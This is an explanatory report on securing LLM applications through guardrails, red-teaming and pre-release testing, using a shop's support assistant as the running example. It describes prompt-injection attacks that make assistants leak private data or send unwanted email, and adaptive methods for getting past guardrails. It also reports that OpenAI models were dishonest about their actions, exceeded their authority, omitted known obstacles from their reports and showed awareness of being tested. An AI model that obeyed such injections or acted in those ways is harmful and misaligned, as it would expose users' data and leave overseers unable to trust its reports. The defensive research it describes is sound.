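The testers run these attacks against the live application or a copy of it. A faithful copy of the shop's assistant would have the same model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and guardrails, with invented customers in the database. Testing a copy without the guardrails doesn't show how well the whole application resists attack. Google's tests, for example, target the Gemini model alone, without the extra protection around the public product, so they measure the model's weakness and not the chance that an attack on a Gemini user would succeed.

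A person or a program must then grade each attempt. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if Gemini actually calls the function that sends data out and includes the user's private information in the call. An email must also be addressed to the attacker. A reply that only contains the text of such a call counts as a failed attack. The shop could grade its tests the same way, using its log of tool calls rather than the assistant's replies, which may not mention a leak.

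When an attack succeeds, the testers try to reproduce it. A model may respond differently to the same email each time, so a single success could be a rare accident or an exploit that works nearly every time. The success may also depend on details of one conversation. Google therefore develops each attack using one set of invented conversations and tests it on 500 others, each containing a different piece of private data.

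The next step is to fix the weaknesses. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. A company that trains its own models can retrain them on the successful attacks. The shop rents its model and cannot retrain it, but it can limit order lookups to the sender's own customer number, change the system prompt or add a runtime rule.

Finally, the testers add the case to the regression suite. They should store the starting conditions and the grading rule with the attack, because a later failure would be hard to interpret without them. They also need to rerun ordinary requests, because a fix that stops the audit email may also stop the assistant from answering genuine complaints. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles, on its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce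 a new risk, which is another reason to repeat the attacks after the fix.

### Old attacks, new attacks and the people who run them

Rerunning the regression suite and searching for new attacks are different jobs. The suite takes little effort to repeat and can run unsupervised after every change. It checks only whether known failures have returned, so a long run of passes may just mean that its attacks are out of date. Searching for new attacks takes more effort, and the results are harder to compare from month to month because the attacks differ each time.

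Automation helps teams continue red-teaming after release. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but they soon could not scale the manual work because the models changed quickly and their responses varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found fully manual testing impractical at Microsoft because of the number of products.

They still consider people essential for choosing which risks matter, recognising new kinds of harm and planning attacks across a whole system. In one Microsoft operation, testers wrote injections by hand to learn which internal functions an application had. They then made the model write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private data. A program that sends thousands of prompts to a model and reads the replies would probably have missed this route, because no single reply was harmful by itself.

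The shop could sensibly let software vary and repeat attacks while people decide what to attack. Someone who knows the returns process may see at once that a false delivery complaint could trigger a refund, but an automated attacker will try this only if somebody has given it refunds as a goal.

### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Teams do not have to build their own tools for this. Three widely used ones are free and open source, but they suit different parts of the cycle. The release dates in the table come from *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026), which compares tools using the projects' own records.

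| Tool | Best suited to | Owner | Licence | Latest release listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning for many known weaknesses | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Building custom attacks, including long conversations | Microsoft | MIT | 4 September 2026 |
| Promptfoo | Automatic checks when developers change an application | OpenAI | MIT | 25 October 2026 |

garak is a command-line scanner. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains that a probe sends prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness, such as data leakage or prompt injection, and a detector judges the replies. By default garak requests ten replies to each prompt and reports the failure rate. Most of its probes use known techniques, though some adapt to the target. In one example from NVIDIA, a version of ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded instructions than an older GPT-3 model, which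 fits Microsoft's point about capable models.

garak can also test an application through its web interface. But its standard detectors examine text, so the shop would have to write its own detector to learn whether a prompt had set off a forbidden database lookup.

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is a framework that testers use to build their own attacks. It can converse with a target over many turns, adapting its approach. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool* lists connections to hosted models, web addresses and web pages, a choice of grading methods, and a database that stores every conversation and score. Testers can also work by hand in a graphical interface. Microsoft (2025) also builds PyRIT into its AI Red Teaming Agent, a cloud service whose support for agents entered public preview in November 2025.

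Promptfoo tests prompts, models and whole applications, and developers can run it automatically whenever they change the code. It is therefore well suited to regression testing, though it can also generate new attacks. The company says that it is now part of OpenAI and that the tool remains open source. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. OpenAI now owns a popular tool for comparing its models with those of its competitors. Users can inspect the code for bias, but they have reason to check who maintains the attack collections and the graders.

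None of these tools has a built-in definition of what would harm the shop's customers. A default scan is reasonable for the first day, but after that most of the value comes from goals and graders that the shop's own staff write.

### What the large programmes have found

Microsoft has the broadest published experience, with more than 80 red-team operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical methods that need full access to a model, and sometimes better. They recommend testing whole systems because attacks that work on a model alone may fail against the finished product, and testing only the model can miss flaws in the databases and filters around it. The paper offers lessons and case studies but no success rates, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how much safer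 the products became.

Unlike Microsoft's programme, Google's provides numbers. Shi and colleagues hid injections in content that Gemini retrieved at a user's request, such as an email or a calendar entry. An attack succeeded if Gemini then sent out a secret from earlier in the conversation. In every scenario, at least one attack method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70 per cent of the test conversations. Creating a highly successful injection against the smaller Flash version cost less than $10.

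The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with correct responses. The training data included attacks that used the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results show whether the training also helped against attacks that used a function it had not covered. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of the best injection each method found when the secret was a passport number.

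| Scenario | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, but it varied greatly by attack. Beam search, which produces strings of random tokens, almost stopped working, while TAP, which writes its attacks in ordinary language, still succeeded nearly every time in the calendar scenario.

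Critics of repeated testing object that a fixed attack set measures memory of old attacks, and Google's results support them. Before making new attacks, Shi and colleagues tested both Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

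The contrast between 18 and 94.6 per cent somewhat overstates the effect, because the lower figure is an average for many old injections across five tools, while the higher one is for the best new injection in a single scenario. The higher figure is still relevant because an attacker would send the best injection.

The objection therefore applies to regression suites, but not to continuous red-teaming that searches for new attacks against the current defences in each round. Old attacks are still worth running. When Google tested eight defences with three methods each, injections developed against the undefended model outperformed those developed against the defended one in 8 of the 24 combinations. A defence can hinder the search for new attacks without making the model safe, and an old attack may then expose the weakness.

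The programme also tested a fix that application developers could copy, which was to end the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information. This cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and may do worse against longer attacks. It could also stop users who want to share the information.

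OpenAI attacks a product that is already in public use. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, which has the model try many approaches and strengthens those that succeed. Before committing to an injection, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and repeats the process several times.

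In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

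In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained model and stronger safeguards for Atlas in response to a new class of attacks found by this programme. Advocates of continuous red-teaming want discoveries to lead to repairs in live products, as happened here. However, OpenAI's account includes no attack success rates from before or after the update, and OpenAI describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

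GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, extends the method. OpenAI trained it alongside defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the training simulated web browsing, email, calendars and code editing. GPT-Red found an attack that OpenAI's researchers said they had not seen before, which inserts a false entry into the target's record of its own reasoning. Help Net Security puts its success rate at over 95 per cent against GPT-5.1 and below 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model trained against GPT-Red.

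According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injections. OpenAI found no increase in refusals of legitimate requests in its tests.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and some of them measure a defender against the attacker it trained with, so a different attacker might do better. Shi and colleagues admit that Google's evaluation has the same weakness, because they used the same methods to produce training data and to test the result. Much of GPT-Red's work happens before a model's release, so its success supports pre-deployment testing as well.

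The shop cannot match these programmes. OpenAI's attacker can read reasoning that the company hides from outsiders, and its training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind. The programmes give the shop a more robust model, and its own tests can concentrate on what the supplier cannot know, such as which customer may see which order.

### How to read an attack success rate

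If the shop's testers make 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. At exactly 3 per cent, each attempt would fail with probability 0.97, and all 100 would fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3 per cent. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so it falls to about 1 per cent after 300 attempts and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

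Small rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and more than 99 per cent in 10,000. A shop that blocks a sender after a few suspicious emails may never face that many attempts from one person, but it might if anyone can open new accounts.

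Both calculations assume that tests are independent, but real tests often aren't. A hundred rewordings of the audit email share one idea and may all fail for the same reason, so they provide little evidence about a different attack. Google's 500 test conversations in each scenario use the same system instructions and user request, so they give a precise rate for that scenario but little information about others. Attackers also learn from failures, which can make later attempts more dangerous.

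An automated grader adds its own errors. Suppose the testers make 1,000 attempts and 10 succeed. The grader detects 9 of them but also marks 2 per cent of the 990 failures as successes, which adds about 20 false results. The report then shows about 29 successes, nearly three times the true number, and about two-thirds are mistakes. The testers can estimate the grader's error rates by checking a random sample of its verdicts by hand. The sample should include attempts marked as failures, because reviewing only the reported successes would not reveal the attack the grader missed.

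Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge simple questions well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Checking the actual tool call avoids most of this unreliability, but a strict rule can miss a related harm. Shi and colleagues often saw Gemini obey an injection and prepare an email to the attacker with the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the private data should have been. Their rule correctly recorded that no private data had leaked, but a tester checking whether outsiders could control the assistant's outgoing mail would have counted the attack as a success.

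Rates from different attack sets cannot be compared, even when they come from the same company. GPT-Red's 84 per cent against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios involving indirect injections, while the 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of attempts at direct ones. The unit alone can make a large difference, because an attacker with 100 independent attempts at each scenario would break 84 per cent of scenarios with a success rate of only 1.8 per cent per attempt. To measure how much safer the newer model is, a tester would have to run the same attacks on both models with the same number of attempts and the same grader, and then let a fresh attacker adapt to each.

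A company's statement that it has red-teamed its product therefore means little without details. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveys the practice and concludes that it is valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A buyer can ask which version the testers attacked, what they counted as success, how many attempts they made and whether they adapted their attacks to the defences.

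### Testing live systems without harming people

Continuous red-teaming can also harm people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a working vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that Andon Labs had built. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent, cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new $100 item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and The Hacker News says new safeguards are being tested. The damage was small, but the same test on a pharmacy's ordering system could leave someone without medicine.

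Testers usually do most of their work on a copy of the system, where they can make thousands of attempts and let attacks run to completion. However, the copy can differ from the real system. Its database account may have narrower permissions, or somebody may have switched on a guardrail in the copy and forgotten to do so in production. Finding such differences requires a few live tests, which can be much gentler than the original attack.

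The shop could create two invented customers in its live database and try to make the assistant send one customer's orders to the other, whose address the testers control. This tests the same weakness as the audit email without accessing real customers' data, provided the attack requests one named record. An attack that requests all orders would retrieve real ones if it succeeded, so testers should run it on the copy. Refund tests could use a test payment account with a limit of a few pence.

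Some attacks leave data behind after the test, such as an invented returns policy in the vector database, so the testers need a list of everything they plant and a way to delete it. They should agree in advance on who can stop the test. They should also limit the rate of requests so that the service stays available, and warn the staff who watch for real attacks, unless the test is meant to check whether those staff notice it. They also need permission from the owners of any connected service, because the shop cannot authorise an attack on its email provider.

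The test records need protection too. PyRIT, for example, stores whole conversations, so a successful live attack could leave customers' details in the testers' database. The attacks are also useful to criminals, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from its products. The shop should restrict access to its regression suite for the same reason, because the suite contains working attacks until the developers have fixed every failure in it.

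## The case for testing before release

Advocates of pre-deployment testing value the freedom to attack a system before anyone depends on it. Testers who attack a live shop have to use invented customers and tiny refunds because real people rely on the system, but before release they can let an attack run until it has copied the whole orders table. Advocates add that before release developers can still change the design, testers can read the source code, and the company can decide not to launch.

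### What is easier before launch

The audit email shows why a flaw is easier to repair before release. In the shop's first design, the model supplies the customer number for each order lookup, and the lookup function also accepts calls without one. Before release, a developer can rewrite the function to take the customer's identity from the application's own records, so that the model no longer determines whose orders are read. The change might take an afternoon. A year later, a staff dashboard and a monthly sales report may depend on the function's old form, and changing it could break both. The shop would then probably add a runtime rule instead and maintain it for years.

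Testers inside the company also have more information than an attacker. Someone who reads the lookup function can find out in minutes that the customer number is optional, while an outsider has to infer this from the assistant's replies. If the company hosts its own model, testers can also examine the model's internal signals. An internal red team can still read the code after launch, but it is easier to change the design in response to what they find before launch.

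The case for testing before release is strongest when the harm can't be undone. A shop can reverse a wrong refund, but it can't take back a customer's address once an attacker has it. If red-teamers find the flaw three weeks after launch, the fix protects only the customers whose data hasn't already leaked.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows when a release test is worth its cost. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant has a serious flaw, a 60 per cent chance that the test would find it, and a 10 per cent chance that an attacker would otherwise exploit it before anyone noticed. If the resulting loss were £2 million, the test would save £24,000 on average, which would justify spending £10,000 on it. If a shop's assistant only answers questions about opening hours, the worst loss might be £20,000. The same test would then save £240, so the shop would do better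 to launch and correct mistakes as they appear. Money is a poor measure of some harms, such as revealing the address of someone who is hiding from a violent partner.

### What a release test contains

A serious test starts with a threat model, a written account of what the shop wants to protect, who might attack it and how they could reach it. It should also list the assumptions behind each defence. For example, a rule that limits lookups to the sender's own orders assumes the application can identify who sent the email. Sender addresses are easy to forge, so an attacker could write in another customer's name and ask for the reply to go elsewhere. Testers know to try this attack if the threat model includes it.

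Threat models often focus on hostile customers. In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) considered a shopping chatbot whose customers are the victims. One attacker controls the application, either as a dishonest developer or as an intruder with stolen credentials. The other can only change the database the chatbot consults.

Reviewers next read the code that builds database queries, interprets tool calls and displays drafts to staff. They also check the application's dependencies, the outside components it uses, against public catalogues of known flaws. This is how the shop would find an order number pasted into SQL or an outdated media program, which might never show up in a conversation with the model.

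In a permission review, testers list what each tool and account can do and compare it with what the assistant needs. They can then log in with the assistant's database account and request another customer's orders without going through the model. If the request works, the shop has found a failure that rewording the system prompt won't fix.

The testers then run the same cycle of attack, grading and repair as in continuous red-teaming on a faithful copy of the complete application. They should also switch off the policy check during some attacks to learn whether lookups continue without it.

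The shop should set its pass criteria before running these tests, because a team that already knows the results will be tempted to call them good enough. The criteria for the support assistant might be as follows.

| Test | Attempts | Result needed for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Request another customer's orders through the assistant's database account | 20 | All refused |
| Make the assistant send one customer's details to someone else | 3,000 | No success |
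| Look up orders while the policy check is switched off | 50 | All refused |
| Send ordinary customer emails | 1,000 | At most 10 wrongly refused |

The first and third tests check fixed code, so a single failure means a bug to repair. The second checks a model whose behaviour varies, so the number of attempts matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the assistant leaks details in 1 of every 1,000 attacks. If attempts are independent, it would pass a 300-attempt test about 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), but a 3,000-attempt test only about 5 per cent.

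The criteria should also forbid rerunning a failed test on an unchanged application. The same leaky assistant would have a more than 20% chance of passing the 3,000-attempt test at least once in five tries.

The team must also decide in advance who grades the attempts, because a change of graders could make an unchanged product appear to improve. Jiang and colleagues had both people and GPT-3.5 judge whether their chatbot's answers met the attacker's goal. For one attack on GPT-4, the people counted 99 per cent of answers as successes, while GPT-3.5 counted 67 per cent.

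Finally, one named person has to make the decision, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. Besides launching or cancelling, that person could release the assistant without its order lookup, or let only staff use it while developers make repairs. OpenAI planned a partial release of this kind for its GPT-6 Astra model, with the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities initially available only to a group of testers. If the person deciding accepts a known failure, the shop should record the reason and a deadline for fixing it.

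### Testing the model and testing the application

Model developers run extensive tests, but their customers can't rely on these alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for two of its models, has sections on prompt injection, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules. Such results can help the shop choose a model, but they can't reveal a fault in the shop's lookup function, because OpenAI's testers have no access to it.

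*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. This account is second-hand and does not specify how adaptive the attacks were. If each indirect attempt independently fails 97.13 per cent of the time, an attacker who sends 25 emails has about a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

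The damage from a successful injection depends on the application. Two shops could both use GPT-6 Sol in an assistant that answers customer emails. If the first shop limits every lookup to the sender's own orders, an attacker sees only their own data. If the second lets the assistant read the whole orders table, the same email exposes every customer's data. The model's score is the same in both shops, so only testing each application would reveal the difference.

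Cross discusses the scores alongside EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Attackers could use the flaw to extract data through indirect injection without any action by the user. The assistant's access to company data and its ability to send that data out are part of the product around the model.

Jiang and colleagues asked their shopping chatbot questions, such as which of two similar products to buy, before and after tampering with its system prompt. Across 50 questions, human graders found a bias towards the attacker's chosen product in 2 per cent of answers from GPT-3.5 and none from GPT-4 before the tampering, and in 97 and 100 per cent afterwards. In a separate test, the researchers poisoned the chatbot's database to make it produce toxic text. Depending on the method, this worked in 78 or 84 per cent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 88 or 100 per cent with GPT-4,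 despite OpenAI's content restrictions.

The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the application or its database, so the rates don't show how hard it would be to gain that control. Newer models may resist some of these attacks, but the researchers' explanation doesn't depend on the model's age. The supplier receives only the finished prompt, not the customer's original question, so it can't check whether the application has changed the question.

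The shop's tests can't replace the supplier's either. A company that rents a model cannot inspect its training or its internal signals, and a few thousand emails about parcels may never trigger a tendency that appears in long, unsupervised tasks.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's tests can reveal such tendencies in time to stop a release. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

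In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains the decision. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also better at finishing long tasks without help. Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and preventing it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain adds that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

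This is good evidence that internal tests can change a commercial decision. The model was more capable than the ones on sale, and OpenAI made its announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it had previously launched products. Because the tests came before release, users never had to wait for a patch. But the explanation comes from OpenAI, and the press accounts give no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set its criteria in advance.

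The next release makes those criteria more important. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a section on "Blocker Deception". thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder this time, but without a published threshold, readers cannot tell whether the model improved enough or the company accepted more risk.

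The GPT-6.1 decision is weak evidence about the safety of any particular application. OpenAI tested the model's general tendencies, which matter more in some products than in others. GPT-6.1 would have had many chances to exceed its authority as a coding agent with open internet access, but few as the shop's assistant, which can look up only the sender's orders. For the same reason, OpenAI's approval of GPT-6.2 does not mean that the shop can switch to it without repeating its own tests.

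### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some model developers to carry out adversarial testing. Its *Article 55*, which took effect on 2 August 2025, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are highly capable models whose failures could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely through the products built on them. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, and must conduct and document adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks.

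Renting such a model does not by itself give the shop this duty. Its supplier's compliance is also little evidence that the assistant is secure, because the duty concerns the model's systemic risks, which do not include a leak from one shop's orders table.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against predefined measures before they go on the market. A tool that screens CVs could fall under this rule, while the shop's assistant probably would not. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A company could therefore run a CV screener for more than a year before the testing duty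 applies.

### What a release test misses

Testers can try only the attacks they know or can devise, and their results start to go out of date as soon as the application, its model or the attackers change. They also work in an artificial setting. The customer emails they invent tend to be short and tidy, while real customers forward long threads in several languages with a photograph of a damaged parcel attached. The test copy may replace the payment service with a stand-in that approves every request, so testers never see what the assistant does when a refund fails halfway.

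Even an elaborate test environment has such gaps. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's coverage, describes a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building. With its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the administrator's encrypted password in all 12 attempts. But the network had no cloud services, real users or security staff watching for intruders, so the result didn't show whether the model could have avoided detection. The National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was still probably better defended than many real ones. That test measured a model's skill at attacking, but a copy of the shop's assistant could similarly mislead its testers if it were easier or harder to attack than the live version.

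Data from an earlier release can make later tests more realistic. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model partly on difficult requests drawn from real use. The shop could test the second version of its assistant this way, after removing customers' details, but it has no such records for testing the first. It could collect some by first releasing the assistant to 1 per cent of its customers, though they would then face some of the risk that the release test was meant to remove.

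A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model held back on some biological tests, but this is an interpretation of mixed results. Application testers can reduce the problem by making their emails and records look real, for example by avoiding names like "Test Customer 1".

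Deadline pressure can undermine even a well-designed test. If the shop wants its assistant running before Christmas and testers report a leak a week before launch, developers may not have time to rewrite the lookup function. They may instead add a sentence to the system prompt, rerun the attacks that worked and declare the problem solved. The shop can reduce this risk by reviewing permissions as soon as a design exists, months before the assistant is ready to attack.

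Testing before release can also harm outsiders, since Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations.

### The three practices compared

| | Runtime protection | Continuous red-teaming | Pre-deployment testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Real requests and, inside the application, the user, the data source and the exact operation | The current application's response to chosen attacks, plus source code if the testers are internal | Source code, design and permissions, plus model internals if the company hosts the model, but little or no real traffic |
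| What it can change | Individual operations, which it can block or hold for approval | Nothing directly, but developers can repair the failures it finds | The design, the permissions and the decision to launch |
| When it acts | During each request | After release, on a schedule or after changes | Before the first release and before each update the company controls |
| Main costs | Delay, false positives and upkeep of rules | Staff and computing time in every round, and precautions on live systems | A later launch, specialist reviewers and a realistic test copy |
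| Failures it cannot detect | Operations that bypass its checks, and harmful ones that satisfy every rule | Attacks that nobody tries, and new faults between rounds | Attacks invented later, and faults that appear only with real data, missing integrations or a supplier's later changes |

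## How much runtime protection stops, and the argument for restricting permissions instead

Runtime protection is the only one of the three practices that can stop an attack in progress, so a buyer needs to know how many attacks it stops. There is no single figure for this because RASP mainly guards against software flaws, guardrails mainly guard against prompt injection, and researchers have tested them separately.

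### RASP against software flaws

*JANUS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared two RASP products, Datadog's and OpenRASP, with several other defences against web deserialization attacks, not prompt injection. Deserialization is the step in which a program turns stored or transmitted data back into objects it can use. An attacker who controls the data can choose objects whose ordinary functions run in a chain that ends in something harmful, such as a system command. One flaw may allow many such chains, so a rule that blocks one may miss another.

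The team set up 16 deployments of six applications, each with a different known flaw. For every deployment, an expert built five attacks with different aims, such as running a command, reading a file or changing the application's settings. One attack was available for configuring the defences. The team held back the other four, 64 across the 16 deployments, until the configurations were final. All 64 worked against the undefended applications. Four further tests per deployment checked that ordinary functions still worked.

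| Defence | Where it acts | Held-out attacks that succeeded (%) | Functionality tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity (15 deployments) | Firewall | 55.0 | 88.3 |
| OpenRASP | Application | 50.0 | 96.9 |
| Datadog RASP | Application | 48.4 | 96.9 |
| Kintsugi | Application and operating system | 20.3 | 95.3 |
| Tetragon | Operating system | 18.8 | 81.2 |
| JANUS | All three | 6.2 | 98.4 |

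The two RASP products rarely broke anything, but about half the attacks got past them. Neither stopped all four attacks on any deployment. Tetragon stopped far more, partly by blocking operations that some legitimate features need. This caused nearly a fifth of the functionality tests to fail.

RASP's results vary widely between applications. On Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, 17 of 20 attacks got past Datadog's product, compared with 14 of 44 on the other five applications. Yang and colleagues explain that generic hooks are placed at particular sensitive operations and miss attacks that reach their goal another way. In one Jenkins deployment, neither RASP product blocked any of the attacks, which used a component that rebuilds objects outside the hooks' reach. Buyers therefore learn more from testing a product on their own software than from the overall figure of about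 50 per cent.

JANUS, the team's own system, prepares its rules before deployment, and the final rules run without a language model. During preparation, one LLM agent varies a known exploit against a copy of the application while another revises the rules at the firewall, in the application and in the operating system. JANUS accepts a new set of rules only if it blocks every attack found so far and passes all the training tests of normal use. In the Jenkins example, the first rule looked for the name of a dangerous object type. The attacking agent got through by writing the same name in a different character encoding. The defending agent then added the type to a filter that Jenkins applies after decoding, so the filter worked regardless of how the name was encoded.

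Yang and colleagues also ran three other automated attackers against every deployment, with up to 200 queries and an hour each. The attackers broke through Datadog's product in 29 of the 48 combinations of attacker and deployment, OpenRASP in 32 and JANUS in 5. When they could read the defences' rules, the numbers rose to 34, 37 and 10.

These are the developers' own results, and the design of the comparison favours JANUS. The team included only deployments where at least one JANUS control could act on the attack. JANUS also starts from a working exploit, so it produces a virtual patch for a known flaw. RASP vendors promise some protection against flaws that nobody has reported. Stopping about half of such attacks without a rule for each flaw would still be useful, but it would not justify leaving a known flaw unpatched.

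The online shop can't use these figures to predict how often RASP would catch SQL commands in an order number, because the study did not test Datadog's check for SQL injection.

### Guardrails against fixed and adaptive attacks

Guardrail tests are either fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, researchers run a stored set of injections written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns from each attempt and rewrites the injection. The same guardrail can do very well in a fixed test and badly in an adaptive one.

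In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

Later results are less uniform. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with both kinds of attack. Its main tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle tasks such as paying bills, sending messages and booking travel. The table gives attack success rates for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

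| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that flags injections | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that flags injections | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's plan, plus a model that checks for conflicting instructions | 2.6 | 6.4 |

Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time. PIGuard prevented almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is helpful but far short of its perfect score in the fixed test. Some of the researchers had helped to develop PIGuard and DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of either.

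The results also depend on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard only 4.6 per cent of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence, so almost any guardrail would look excellent in a fixed test on that model. A vendor's attack success rate means little unless the vendor also gives the rate without its product.

Some defences withstood adaptive attacks. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of privileges, let through 7.7 per cent of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Of the five strongest defences in the fixed test, it was the only one against which the adaptive attacker made no progress. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found a similar result with another small model. Progent cut the attack success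 rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. They call this one small data point because they tried a single attack template on a weak model.

Output filters can work well when the defender knows exactly what to block. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks through an output filter in 15,000 adaptive attacks typed directly to the model. Every defence that relied on a model's judgement eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. The shop could use such a filter to protect an internal password, which should never appear in a reply. A customer's address is harder to protect this way, because the assistant may legitimately send it to that customer.

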